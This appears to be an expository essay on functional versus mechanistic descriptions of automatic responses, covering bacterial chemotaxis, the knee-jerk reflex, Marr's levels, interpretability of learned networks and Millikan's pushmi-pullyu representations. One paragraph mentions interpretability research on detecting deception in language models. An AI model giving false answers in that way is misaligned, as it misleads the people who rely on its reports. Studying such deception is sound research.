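# Functional and implementational descriptions of automatic responses, in simple organisms and learned networks

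## One bacterium's turn described in four ways

An automatic response is a behaviour that a given condition reliably triggers without deliberation. A frog snaps at a small dark thing moving past it, and a swimming bacterium changes course when the water around it stops getting richer in food. Computer programs that learn from examples have automatic responses too. For example, a language model, which produces text, refuses certain requests whoever makes them. Researchers describe what happens between the condition and the behaviour in two vocabularies. A functional description gives what a part or process does for the system, what it computes or what it is for, as in "This cell detects prey." An implementational description gives the physical parts that carry the process out, and how they do it, as in "This cell fires when sodium flows in through these channels."

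Researchers often give conflicting functional descriptions of the same response. One calls an inner state a perception, another calls it a classification, a motive or a command, and it isn't always obvious what would settle the matter. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a good case for examining this disagreement because biologists know its chemistry so well. Armitage (2024), in *Twists and turns*, calls bacterial swimming "probably the best understood behavioural system in biology". If researchers still disagree about how to describe the function of one of this cell's molecules, a lack of chemical knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason.

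### Runs, tumbles and the path from receptor to motor

*E. coli* is about a thousandth of a millimetre across. It swims by rotating several long helical filaments, called flagella, each with its own motor in the cell wall. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along a gently curved path, called a run. When one or more turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, jerking about almost on the spot until it points in a new direction. The new direction tends to be closer to the old one than chance would make it. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, a review of the field, gives a mean angle of 68 degrees between successive runs in a thin liquid, where chance would give 90.

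Most accounts repeat the figures in Berg (1988), *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, which gives about one second for the average run and a tenth of a second for the average tumble. (Chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals.) These figures go back to 1972, when Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked 35 cells and got 0.86 and 0.14 seconds. Kurzthaler, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and Control of the Run-and-Tumble Dynamics of Escherichia Coli*, averaged over between ten thousand and a million cells and got much longer times, 2.39 and 0.38 seconds, although their cells also spent 86 percent of the time running. *E. coli bacterium tumbling in bulk and close to surfaces* (2025), a simulation study, takes 0.1 to 0.3 seconds as the typical range for a tumble. A general description can't be much more exact than saying that a run lasts a second or two and a tumble is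 much shorter.

Runs end at random. Berg describes their durations as exponentially distributed, so the chance of a tumble in the next instant does not depend on how long the run has lasted. If the mean duration is $\tau$, the share of runs lasting longer than $t$ is $e^{-t/\tau}$. About 5 percent of runs last more than three seconds if the mean is one second, and about 22 percent do if it is two. The cell can navigate by changing $\tau$ alone. When a run carries it toward more of an attractant (a chemical, usually a nutrient, that the cells gather around), the mean gets longer, and over many runs the cell drifts toward the source without steering toward it.

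Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*, set out the chemistry behind the longer run:

1. Molecules of the attractant, for instance the amino acid aspartate, bind to receptors that span the cell's inner membrane.
2. On the inner side, the receptors hold an enzyme, CheA, which attaches phosphate groups to itself and passes them on to a small protein, CheY. Binding on the outside makes CheA less active.
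3. Less CheY therefore carries a phosphate. A further enzyme, CheZ, keeps stripping phosphates off, so the level drops quickly once the supply does.
4. CheY with a phosphate attached (CheY-P for short) binds to the motors and favours clockwise turning. With less of it around, the motors go on turning counterclockwise.
5. The flagella stay in their bundle and the run lengthens.

A drop in attractant drives the same chain the other way, toward more CheY-P, clockwise turning and a tumble. *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli*, a doctoral thesis, reports that the motor responds 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after a chemical is added. For the fourth step, *Structural basis of the bacterial flagellar motor rotational switching* provides electron-microscope structures from the related bacterium *Salmonella*, which show CheY sitting in a groove on the motor's inner ring. When CheY binds, the ring shifts and reverses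 the orientation of the pieces that take up the torque.

A slower pair of enzymes resets the receptors, so CheY-P returns to its resting level whenever the concentration outside holds steady. This matters for the labels because the CheY-P level therefore follows changes in concentration over the last few seconds and is a poor guide to how much attractant there is.

### What to call a high level of CheY-P

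Suppose the level has just risen. One can call this state a perception (conditions are getting worse), a classification (worse rather than not worse), a motive (avoid this) or an action (turn now). All four descriptions are natural, but each fits poorly with a different part of the biology.

The case for perception rests on how closely the signal follows the outside world. By Berg's figures, one more occupied aspartate receptor, out of some 600, briefly raises the share of time a motor spends turning counterclockwise by about a tenth. Berg also found that runs up a gradient get longer but runs down it do not get shorter, because the cells don't respond to a gradual enough decline, so "getting worse" is not quite what the signal follows. He calls *E. coli* an "optimist", and in Atlas of Science's *How bacteria swim* he gives the second half of its rule as "if it is getting worse, don't worry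 about it". HTYP's *Variation and Selection of Behavior*, an online copy of a textbook chapter by the psychologist John Staddon, gives a different rule, "When things are getting worse, tumble". That rule summarises experiments in which the concentration fell abruptly, which does make the cells tumble much more. Berg points out that in the wild, diffusion smooths out such large jumps before a cell could meet them. In an ordinary gentle gradient, then, the signal separates improving from not improving, and anyone who calls the state a perception should probably describe its content that way.

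Perceptions can also be mistaken, and bacteria do make something like a mistake. Keegstra, Avgidis and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous switching in a protein signalling array reveals near-critical cooperativity*, put fluorescent tags on CheY and CheZ so that the light from a single living cell showed how active its CheA was. They used cells that lacked the resetting enzymes and had only one kind of receptor. In 204 of 1,414 such cells, CheA activity jumped back and forth between almost fully on and almost fully off with no attractant or repellent in the liquid. Someone who favours the perceptual label will say that these cells misperceive, but it is equally justified to use the action label and say that they issue a command for no reason. Keegstra and colleagues explain the jumps without either label, by proposing that neighbouring units in the receptor array influence each other strongly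 enough that thousands of molecules flip together.

Classification has a different problem, which is that the amount of CheY-P is a graded quantity and a classification sorts things into kinds. Something close to sorting does happen one step later. According to *Reassessing the Standard Chemotaxis Framework for Understanding Biased Migration in Helicobacter pylori*, the probability of clockwise turning rises with CheY-P along a very steep S-shaped curve, with a Hill coefficient (the usual measure of such steepness) of about 10 to 20. If $c$ is the level of CheY-P, $K$ the level at which the motor spends half its time turning clockwise and $n$ the Hill coefficient, the standard form of the curve is

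$$P(\text{clockwise}) = \frac{c^n}{K^n + c^n}$$

With $n$ between 10 and 20, a rise in CheY-P of roughly 25 to 55 percent takes the motor from turning clockwise a tenth of the time to nine tenths of the time. The fairly sharp line between the two classes therefore comes from the motor's response, so the label suits CheY-P and the motor together better than it suits the protein alone.

One reason to call the state a motive is that many different conditions feed into it. Berg lists receptors for serine, aspartate, ribose, galactose and short chains of amino acids, and some of these receptors also respond to repellents such as leucine and nickel. They all act on the same few motors through the same pathway, so the level of CheY-P doesn't show which chemical changed. It is more like a running summary of how things are going. In his simulation of a swimming cell, Berg half-jokingly gave the name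 "happiness" to a signal that makes longer runs more likely, and so rises when CheY-P falls. Staddon's chapter, in the HTYP transcription, describes the arrangement as "a complete motivational system", since it handles both good and bad events. But a motive in the ordinary sense can lead to several behaviours. A thirsty rat will drink, walk to where the water was yesterday or press a lever. In the swimming cell, CheY-P links many causes to a single effect, and whether that is enough for a motive depends a good deal on what one means by the word.

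Experiments that change the CheY-P level directly support the action label. Cells without CheY run and never tumble, as Kargeti and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work, while cells without CheZ have too much CheY-P and tumble most of the time. Kurzthaler and colleagues built a strain whose CheZ production can be adjusted continuously with a chemical added during growth. As they raised the dose, the population went from constant tumbling to long, smooth runs. The distance a cell covers before losing its heading grew about a hundredfold, while its speed hardly changed. The liquid did not get better or worse for the cells in these experiments, so the change in behaviour must have come from inside the cells.

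Even so, "become likelier to turn" would be more accurate than "turn now." The signal sets how often a motor switches direction, but the moment of each switch is random, and Berg cites experiments in which the motors of a single cell did not switch together. Clockwise rotation also produces a tumble only in a body like that of *E. coli*. The cholera bacterium has one flagellum, at one end, and *Chemotaxis and Related Signaling Systems in Vibrio cholerae* describes how CheY-P makes it rotate clockwise and pull the cell backward. *Helicobacter pylori*, which lives in the stomach, also backs up when its flagella turn clockwise. Here the standard account predicts an odd error. A cell that is already backing away from a source of attractant meets less and less of it, so CheY-P rises, the flagella keep turning clockwise, and the cell keeps backing away. The two labels are hard to tell apart in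 *E. coli*, but they differ in this case, because a perception that things are getting worse would be correct, while an instruction to escape worsening conditions would keep the cell moving into them.

Staddon offers a reason why they are hard to tell apart. In *Reflexes* (2016), a later version of part of the same textbook, he writes that in simple orienting mechanisms the "familiar psychological categories of motivation, cognition, sensation, and perception are all fused". His example is *Paramecium*, a single-celled swimmer that backs off and turns when it meets a sudden change for the worse. It is sensitive to light, heat and many chemicals, but it can respond to them only by changing the speed or direction of its movement. He contrasts it with a boxer, who ducks by reflex as a fist comes at his face and then, if the duck works, is likely to follow a planned attack. The boxer can see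 a punch coming and respond in any of several ways, so "perceived the punch" and "ducked" describe different things.

Staddon's remark is about whole mechanisms, but extending it to a single protein seems reasonable for CheY-P, because the path from many receptors to few motors narrows there. "Fused" could mean that one state really does all four jobs, which is close to the philosopher Ruth Millikan's idea of pushmi-pullyu representations, states that describe and direct at once. Or it could mean that the four words don't mark real differences in a creature this simple, and that we carry the distinctions over from animals in which they matter.

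### Which label, and what any label adds to the chemistry

The four labels raise two questions. The first is which label fits best. All four are functional, so someone could know every chemical step and still be undecided. The second is how any functional description relates to the chemical account, and this question would remain even if everyone agreed on "command". It is also an old question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* reports that the ancient physician Galen ranked explanation by a part's purpose above explanation by causes alone.

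The bacterium's signal had a functional description before anyone could name the molecule that implemented it. In the 1970s the biochemist Daniel Koshland proposed a "response regulator" that he called X. As HTYP presents the proposal, X was whatever substance determined by its concentration whether the cell swam or tumbled, and in the worked example a high level of X suppressed tumbling. CheY-P fills a similar role, but a high level of it causes tumbling. Koshland's description of the job was still right, even though the guess about the direction of the effect was wrong. Different parts can also do the same job. Kargeti and colleagues point out that many bacteria have no CheZ and use other enzymes to remove the phosphate from CheY.

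"Function" has two senses. Allen and Bekoff trace one to Millikan and the other to the philosopher Robert Cummins, and they hold that biology has a use for both. In Millikan's sense, a part's function is its selected function, the effect for which natural selection, or a process like it, kept the part. In Cummins's sense, it is the part's causal role, which is whatever the part now contributes to some capacity of the whole system, regardless of its history. The two usually coincide, but they separated for a while in an experiment by Kargeti and colleagues. The researchers deleted CheR, one of the two resetting enzymes, which left cells that hardly tumbled and could not spread through soft agar. Then, for thirty rounds, they selected the cells that spread furthest. The surviving lines recovered up to about half of the normal spread, and seven of eight had a mutation in the gene for the serine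 receptor, which probably made the receptor more active and so restored tumbling. When such a mutation first appeared, the altered receptor already had the causal role of restoring tumbles, but it had no selected function until that effect had helped its carriers spread further than their rivals.

Philosophers of science use "mechanism" to mean a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce the behaviour to be explained. The five steps from attractant to longer run describe a mechanism in this sense. A detector is a state or cell that is reliably active when a certain condition holds, and a command is a state or cell whose activity reliably brings about a certain behaviour. A single state can meet both definitions, and CheY-P comes close to doing so if "reliably" allows for changes in probability. The word a researcher chooses may depend on the experiment. Someone who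 only recorded the level of CheY-P while attractants came and went would be inclined to call it a detector, while someone who only raised and lowered the level and watched the cells swim would be inclined to call it a command.

The same choice of words comes up for learned networks, the programs behind today's language models. Such a network consists of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from earlier neurons by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed formula to the sum. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs come close to what its makers want, so it plays the part that natural selection plays in the selected function of a protein. The numbers that the network computes for a particular input are its activations. They change with every input while the weights stay fixed, much as the level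 of CheY-P changes from second to second in a cell while its genes stay the same. The activations of a layer with a thousand neurons define a point in a space with a thousand axes, and a direction is a line in that space along which researchers think some concept or tendency varies. A feature is any unit of this activity, whether a single neuron or a direction, that researchers try to describe in words. If the activations move along a certain direction whenever a request is dangerous and the model then refuses, one can call the movement a recognition of danger or a command to refuse. Anyone with access to the network can read all its weights and activations, but a complete list of these numbers is not yet a step-by-step account like the five steps from aspartate to a longer run.

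## How functional and mechanistic explanations differ

When a doctor taps the tendon just below a patient's kneecap, the lower leg kicks forward. The tap stretches the large muscle at the front of the thigh, and sensors inside the muscle, called spindles, fire as it lengthens. Their nerve fibres run to the spinal cord and connect directly to the same muscle's motor neurons, the nerve cells that make it contract. The muscle then shortens and the leg swings up. Branches of these fibres also act through an extra cell in the spinal cord to quiet the motor neurons of the muscles at the back of the thigh, which would otherwise resist the kick.

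This is a good answer to "Why did the leg kick?", but there are others. The same loop helps people stand, because a knee that starts to buckle also stretches the thigh muscle, and the reflex straightens the knee again. One could also explain how the connections grow in an embryo. These answers are compatible, and researchers have several schemes for sorting them. The schemes of the zoologist Niko Tinbergen, the vision researcher David Marr and the philosopher Robert Cummins are probably the best known, and each divides the answers differently.

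### The knee jerk in the schemes of Tinbergen, Marr and Cummins

In a 1963 paper on the aims and methods of ethology, the biological study of behaviour, Tinbergen asked four questions about any behaviour: what causes it at the time, how it develops in the individual, how it helps the animal survive and how it evolved. The knee jerk is caused by the chain of events from spindle to kick, and it helps the animal survive by steadying the leg. The reflex also changes during development. In newborns, a tap on the tendon often excites the opposing muscle too, and this fades as the child grows. Biologists study the reflex's evolution by comparing species, and they find muscle spindles in four-limbed vertebrates but not in most fish.

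Tinbergen wanted researchers to give equal attention to each of his four questions and to integrate the answers, as Beer recounts in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* (2020). His earlier work is a reason to take integration seriously. In 1951 he had described instinct as a built-in motivational system that worked rather like a hydraulic device. Critics objected that the model had little physiological credibility, and he largely conceded the point. Taborsky (2014) thinks the four questions owe their influence partly to a misunderstanding of the 1963 paper's purpose, but they are still a useful checklist.

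In his 1982 book *Vision*, Marr complained that neuroscientists kept learning more about the parts of the brain without getting much closer to understanding what it does. He distinguished three levels at which one can study a system that processes information. The computational level concerns the task and why it is the right task. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

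He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate the levels with a cash register. Its task is addition. It could represent numbers in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and a decimal machine adds the last digits first and carries when a sum exceeds nine. Gears or silicon can carry out these steps. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), Ku, Campbell and colleagues repeat Marr's argument that addition is the right task because it gives the same total whatever order the items go through in, as shoppers expect.

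For the knee jerk, the task is to hold the muscle's length steady against sudden disturbances, and it suits a leg whose load keeps changing. A simple algorithm for this task makes the command to the muscle, $u$, depend on how far and how fast the muscle has lengthened:

$$u = a\,(L - L_0) + b\,\frac{dL}{dt}$$

Here $L$ is the muscle's length, $L_0$ is the length to be held, and $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the two corrections. A doctor's tap changes $L$ only slightly but very quickly, so the kick comes mostly from the second term, and a slow push on the tendon doesn't produce one. A different algorithm could send a burst of fixed size whenever the stretch passed some threshold. It would perform the same task but handle small disturbances worse. The spindles, nerve fibres and motor neurons belong to the implementation.

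In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Cummins explains a system's capacity by its other capacities. *Dispositionalism and dysfunction* summarises the method as decomposing the capacity into simpler ones organised in a particular way, and treating an item's function as its causal role. For example, the leg's capacity to resist a stretch breaks down into the capacities to register lengthening, pass on a graded signal, contract one muscle and relax its opponent. The contraction and relaxation have to happen together, after the other two steps.

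The schemes differ most clearly in where they put particular facts:

| Fact about the reflex | Tinbergen | Marr | Cummins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindle fibres connect directly to motor neurons | Causation | Implementation | Outside the analysis (it concerns what carries out a step) |
| A faster stretch produces a stronger contraction | Causation | Algorithm | One of the simpler capacities |
| Resisting a stretch keeps a standing leg from buckling | Survival value | Computational level | A larger capacity to which the reflex contributes |
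| In newborns, a tap also excites the opposing muscle | Development | No place | No place |
| Most fish lack spindles | Evolution | No place | No place |

Tinbergen's question about causes therefore covers both the algorithm and the implementation, which Marr carefully separated. Marr's "why" comes close to Tinbergen's survival value, but one can also answer it for a cash register, to which survival doesn't apply. Cummins leaves out history. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* (1993) agrees with him that a functional analysis explains what a system can do now and not how its parts came to be there, but disagrees with his further claim that history is irrelevant to a part's function.

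The knee-jerk kick is a by-product of a reflex whose selected function is presumably to keep the limb steady. A Cummins-style analysis works equally well for kicking and for steadying the limb, so someone has to choose which capacity to analyse. A neurologist may find the kick more useful.

When the kick is missing, the neurologist will suspect that something has gone wrong. But if a nerve's function is only what it contributes now, a severed nerve seems to have no function that it could fail to perform. *Dispositionalism and dysfunction* calls the usual argument for this conclusion deeply flawed and makes room for dysfunction within Cummins's approach. Neander, in *Functional analysis and the species design* (2017), goes further and argues that physiologists don't use Cummins's notion as he originally defined it. She thinks they rely partly on a notion of normal function, which helps them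 explain how a body operates even though having a normal function doesn't itself cause anything.

### Why Marr's levels are not levels of size

Marr's three levels do not correspond to physical size, and all of them can apply to a small part of an animal as well as to the whole. A muscle spindle, for example, is only a few millimetres long. Its task is to signal the length of the muscle and how fast it is changing. It represents these quantities by its firing rate, using channels in the nerve endings that open when the tissue stretches. All three levels therefore apply to the spindle as well as to the leg. They also apply to a motor neuron, which adds up excitation and inhibition and fires when the total is high enough.

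A mechanism can be divided into smaller and smaller parts. A leg contains muscles, a muscle contains spindles, and a spindle contains channels. One can ask what each of these does as well as what it consists of, so a researcher can describe a part of any size functionally. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), treat physical scale, Marr's levels and how much detail a description leaves out as independent of each other.

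Explaining a system at the computational level often requires looking beyond the system itself. If the image of a ball expands equally in all directions, the ball may be about to hit the viewer, and the rate of expansion indicates how soon. This follows from geometry and the way balls move, so no examination of the eye would reveal it. Likewise, a physiologist who fully understood the spinal cord but didn't know about gravity would have trouble explaining what the stretch reflex is good for.

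"Implementation" is also broader than it sounds. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which is about how to assess consciousness in AI systems, divides the implementational level into causal structure, the functions of an organism, and the coupling between an organism and its environment. In the knee-jerk reflex, these would be the wiring of the spinal cord, the reflex's part in keeping the body upright, and the interaction between the leg and the ground. Most people would call the second a function, so an "implementational" account can contain functional descriptions, even when everyone cites Marr.

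### Are functional analyses unfinished mechanisms?

In 2011 the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that a functional analysis is a mechanism sketch, which is a mechanistic explanation with some of its parts left blank. Their argument is roughly that anyone who analyses the knee jerk into registering, signalling and contracting is claiming that something in the body does each of these jobs. Only some physical structures could do them, so facts about the parts can prove the analysis wrong. Someone who makes no claim about what is in the body has described only one way a leg might resist a stretch, and hasn't explained how this leg does. Either way, the explanation improves as researchers fill in the parts, and once they have filled in all of them, it describes a mechanism.

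The stretch reflex provides some support for this. The brain can tighten tiny muscle fibres inside the spindles, which in effect changes $L_0$ in the equation above. In the 1950s, some physiologists proposed that the brain starts voluntary movements this way, by choosing a new length and letting the reflex pull the muscle to it. This was a sensible functional analysis, and an engineer could build a machine that worked like that. Around 1970, however, recordings from the nerves of awake people showed that the spindles increased their firing only after the muscle had begun to contract. This fact about the timing of the parts ruled out the proposal, because it meant the reflex could not have started the movement.

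Blanks can also be productive. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model of the electrical impulse in a nerve cell, which adds up the currents that different ions carry across the cell's membrane:

$$I = C\frac{dV}{dt} + g_K n^4 (V - V_K) + g_{Na} m^3 h\,(V - V_{Na}) + g_l (V - V_l)$$

$I$ is the total current, $C$ the membrane's capacitance and $V$ the voltage across it. The next two terms are the potassium and sodium currents, and the last is a small leak of other ions. Each $g$ is a conductance, and each subscripted $V$ is the voltage at which that ion's current would stop. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the behaviour of $n$, $m$ and $h$ to fit their measurements. Biologists found only years later that these quantities correspond to features of gates in the channels that let ions through.

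Craver regards the original model as a sketch because it leaves out the gates. The philosopher Arnon Levy thinks it was already mechanistic, since it explains the total current by what each type of ion does. They disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs, but nobody disputes that the model could generate the shape of the impulse before the gates were known. An explanation can therefore be incomplete by Craver's standard and still predict very well.

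Philosophers who think functional explanation is autonomous, meaning it can stand on its own, usually reply that one function can have many implementations. Cash registers can have gears or chips, and two species of bacteria can follow the same rule for finding food with opposite chemistry. An explanation that covers every implementation can't mention the parts of any one. On this view, adding details about the gears would make the explanation narrower, not more complete.

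This reply seems right about generality. Someone who wants to know why all cash registers give the same total for the same shopping needs arithmetic, and details about gears would get in the way. But it doesn't follow that arithmetic fully explains any particular register. A register that gives wrong totals above 9,999 probably does so because it has only four wheels. Whether a description fits many implementations also separates functional descriptions from mechanistic ones less neatly than the reply implies. "A sensor in the muscle excites the motor neurons of that muscle" describes a mechanism, and it is true of cats and people whose nerves differ in many ways. Piccinini and Craver can accept that a description of a mechanism may leave out detail on purpose.

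A harder case for Piccinini and Craver is an explanation that was never about parts. *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology* distinguishes two questions about a capacity: which other capacities of the whole system give rise to it, and what the system is made of. Suppose a passenger stays on her feet in a lurching bus because she can notice a lurch quickly, take a fast step and grab a rail. She does all of these as a whole person, and the explanation doesn't assign any of them to an organ. Piccinini and Craver would say that until someone describes the parts, the explanation tells us only how she might stay on her feet. That seems too strict, because it does explain why she copes better than a passenger who can't step quickly.

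*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) raises another difficult case. It argues that rules and symbols may correctly describe the problem people solve when, for example, they use language, while the mechanism in their heads is more like a neural network that approximates the rules extremely well but not perfectly. If so, it would be a mistake to look for the part that stores each rule. The symbolic description would still be useful at the computational level, but it wouldn't be a sketch of the underlying mechanism. Piccinini and Craver could respond that such a description only specifies what needs explaining. This is plausible if the description only lists inputs and outputs, but less so if it also explains why certain outputs are right.

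There is good evidence that facts about parts can refute a functional analysis, so anyone who proposes one should expect it to be tested against such facts. There is much weaker support for the claim that all functional analyses are incomplete descriptions of mechanisms.

### What counts as an explanation of a network

This dispute takes an unusual form for learned networks. Their weights and activations are all available, so the missing information is about their functions, whereas researchers studying the nerve cell in 1952 lacked information about its parts.

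A full trace of any network's computation, with every multiplication and addition in order, is a complete explanation of its output, because it proves that the input produces that output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), call this the "straightforward explanation" and consider it trivial. A language model with seven billion weights performs about fourteen billion multiplications and additions for each word or fragment of a word. The trace of one refusal would prove that the request led to the refusal, but it would not help predict whether the model would refuse the same request in different words.

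Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations at the algorithmic and computational levels instead. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate results match the network's activations layer by layer. This is stricter than requiring the same final answers, since two programs can produce the same sums by different methods. A full trace of the activations is perfectly faithful, so faithfulness alone isn't enough, and they also want explanations to be compact. How compact an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to guarantee that a model is safe will need more detail than someone who wants to nudge its behaviour.

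The name "mechanistic interpretability" can be misleading. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude explanations by purpose, such as "The heart exists to pump blood", and ask for a causal chain without gaps. But the chain they have in mind is an algorithm that runs on representations, and Marr placed algorithms above the implementation level. Much of what network researchers call mechanistic would therefore look to Cummins like functional analysis, with the added requirement that they can find each step in the network.

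### Applying Marr's levels to training and to trained networks

Marr's levels can be applied either to the process that trains a network or to the trained network. Davies and Khakzar, in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), discuss an earlier proposal by Hamrick and Mohamed that applies them to the training process. Its example is the Deep Q-Network, a type of program that learns from rewards how to act. The computational level is the task of turning observations into the actions that earn the most reward, the algorithm is the learning procedure, and the implementation includes the network's architecture and settings. Davies and Khakzar find this useful for people who design such programs, but point out that it does not describe what a trained network represents or which steps it has learned to carry out. In Tinbergen's terms, the proposal addresses development but not causation.

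Without further work, applying the levels to a trained network doesn't help either. We can say only that the activations are the representations and that running the network is the algorithm, which is little better than the full trace. Davies and Khakzar conclude that researchers have to interpret the network first. They distinguish semantic interpretation, which means identifying what the activations stand for, from algorithmic interpretation, which means working out what the network does with them.

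Vilas and colleagues work through an example in more detail. A language model given "The capital of France is" will usually continue with "Paris". They define a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, here France, capital and Paris, and the task is to supply the attribute from the other two. In a possible algorithm, based on earlier experiments, the model raises the scores of words associated with France and of words associated with capitals, combines the scores and picks the highest-scoring word. Vilas and colleagues add a level of basic operations between the algorithm and the implementation. Their candidate for this level is a kind of memory in which one set of numbers detects a pattern and a paired set supplies the associated information. Particular layers of the network could implement this memory.

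Vilas and colleagues also criticise many studies for finding a component that affects a behaviour without working out what the component does. They cite experiments on models in which finding the layers that carried a fact did not show where to intervene to edit it. Piccinini and Craver worried about the reverse problem, psychologists who name operations without identifying parts. Vilas and colleagues do not object to mechanism sketches as such, provided that somebody intends to fill them in.

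He et al. use deception as an example. At the implementation level, researchers might look for the circuits involved when a model gives a false answer. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model combines its representation of the truth with whatever makes it answer falsely. At the computational level, they have to decide what would count as lying for an AI system. He et al. thought that most existing research was about implementation and that the computational level, which may matter most, had received little attention.

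These 2024 papers were first proposals for organising research on what goes on inside trained networks, and they took their examples from existing results. Ku and colleagues made a stronger case in 2025 by describing predictions derived from the computational level alone. People write a network's training objective, so in this respect they know more about its task than about any animal's. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. McCoy and colleagues had reasoned that such models should therefore do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where its frequency should not matter. When they asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 percent of the time if it was 29. It also decoded 51 percent of messages in a simple cipher when the message was a likely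 sentence, and 13 percent when it was an unlikely string of words.

Those differences are large, and they could be predicted without looking inside the model. But the training objective doesn't fully describe what the trained model does. It describes what training rewarded, so it is closer to a selected function than to a causal role. Chat models also have more than one objective, because they are trained further after learning to predict text. And as Vilas and colleagues note, different algorithms can produce the same capacity, so knowing the task isn't enough to tell how a network performs it.

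Other recent work has mostly been about how the levels can mislead, for example when researchers infer a function from a pattern of activity. *Representation biases* (2025) reviews evidence that two systems can have similar representations without performing the same computation. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) recalls an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor running video games. Parts of the chip seemed to respond selectively, much as brain cells do, although they have no such specialised roles in the games. The paper says current research on networks makes the same mistake with "correlation maps". This is fair for some of the methods it criticises, but not for activation patching. Researchers who use activation patching replace some of a network's activations and see how the output changes, so they are testing causes.

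Researchers can also mistake the level of their own theory. The surprisal of a word is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the word's probability given what came before it. A well-known theory holds that people find words with higher surprisal harder to process. At the computational level, this theory should not depend on how anyone calculates $p$. But researchers often take the values of $p$ from whichever language model best fits human data. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) argues that this means choosing a particular algorithm, and that the results are then hard to use as support for a computational-level theory.

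Some researchers have suggested asking Tinbergen's questions about machines too. He et al. recommend them to AI researchers, and *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) refers to them in arguing that one can't fully understand complex systems, including machines, without studying their behaviour directly. Training is an obvious counterpart to development. The counterpart to evolution is less clear, and Vilas et al. warn that neither the learning nor the evolution of animals carries over easily to artificial systems.

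### Do networks blur algorithm and implementation?

Ku and colleagues say that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels. They put the study of circuits, groups of connected units that together produce some behaviour, under implementation, while Davies and Khakzar put the search for circuits under algorithmic interpretation. Two researchers could therefore agree on every detail of a circuit and still assign it to different levels, which gives some support to Ku and colleagues' claim.

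The distinction between algorithm and implementation is unclear partly because a network's weights could belong to either. If the weights are the algorithm, only the computer chips are the implementation, and moving a network to another machine changes the implementation but not the algorithm. This keeps the distinction clear, but it makes the algorithm as long and unreadable as the list of weights. If the weights belong to the implementation, as Ku et al. and Ayonrinde and Jaburi both assume, the algorithm is a simpler description that researchers have to extract, and where it begins depends on how much detail they drop.

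A cash register's algorithm is easy to separate from its implementation because an engineer chose a method of adding and then built something to carry it out. Reflexes blur this line, at least to some extent. The equation for the stretch reflex looks like an algorithm, but its speed term is there largely because of how the spindle's tissue and nerve endings respond to stretch. No separate part of the spinal cord calculates $dL/dt$. If networks also blur the line between algorithm and implementation, they are probably not unusual among systems that nobody designed step by step.

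## Whether one internal state can both report and command

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that in the simplest cases a single state can both report how things are and command a response. On this view, a high level of CheY-P in a swimming bacterium could be both a report that conditions are not improving and an instruction to turn.

Ruth Millikan distinguishes directive content, which concerns what to do and can go unfulfilled, from descriptive content, which concerns how things are and can be false. She explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries can be a shopping list, which has directive content, or an inventory, which has descriptive content. If the list includes milk but the bag contains none, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a shopping list and in the list when it is an inventory. Millikan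 calls representations with both kinds of content "pushmi-pullyu representations", after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end.

### Why the simplest representations might be double

When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks to her. Millikan derives the call's content from its selected function, an approach called teleosemantics. The call's function is to get the chicks to come and eat, so its directive content is roughly "come here now and eat!" Coming to the hen feeds the chicks only if there is food where she is, so the call also has the descriptive content "here's food now". In general, a state's directive content is the outcome it has the function of guiding its user to produce, and its descriptive content is the condition that must hold for the user's normal response to produce that outcome.

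Because functions can fail, this account allows for frequent mistakes. Millikan points out that the eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. A call can therefore mean that there is food even if hens often call when there is none, as long as the successes explain why hens still call and chicks still come.

Millikan also argues that a representation that both describes and directs is simpler than one that does only one of these. A chick with a purely descriptive state, "there is food over there", would do nothing about it unless it also had a goal, such as eating, and some way of combining the two. A purely directive state, "eat", would be equally useless without information about where the food is. Both therefore require at least simple practical inference. The hen's call requires none, because a change in where she finds food directly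 changes where the chicks go. Millikan infers that beliefs and desires probably evolved later, as more specialised versions of states that once did both jobs.

This is a good argument about what an animal needs to use each type of state, but it doesn't establish that any particular animal has the double type. Millikan assumes that the hen's call was selected for only one effect on the chicks and that the chicks don't reason their way to the food. She calls both assumptions reasonable, and they probably are, but observations could overturn them. Honeybees are a less clear case. A returning bee's dance indicates the direction and distance of nectar, and Millikan accepts evidence that it makes other bees mark the place on an inner map. She still considers the mark double, provided that bees use it only to fly there for nectar. But she also notes that bees ignore a dance that indicates a place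 where they know there is a large body of water. If so, something else a bee has learned can stop it from acting on the dance.

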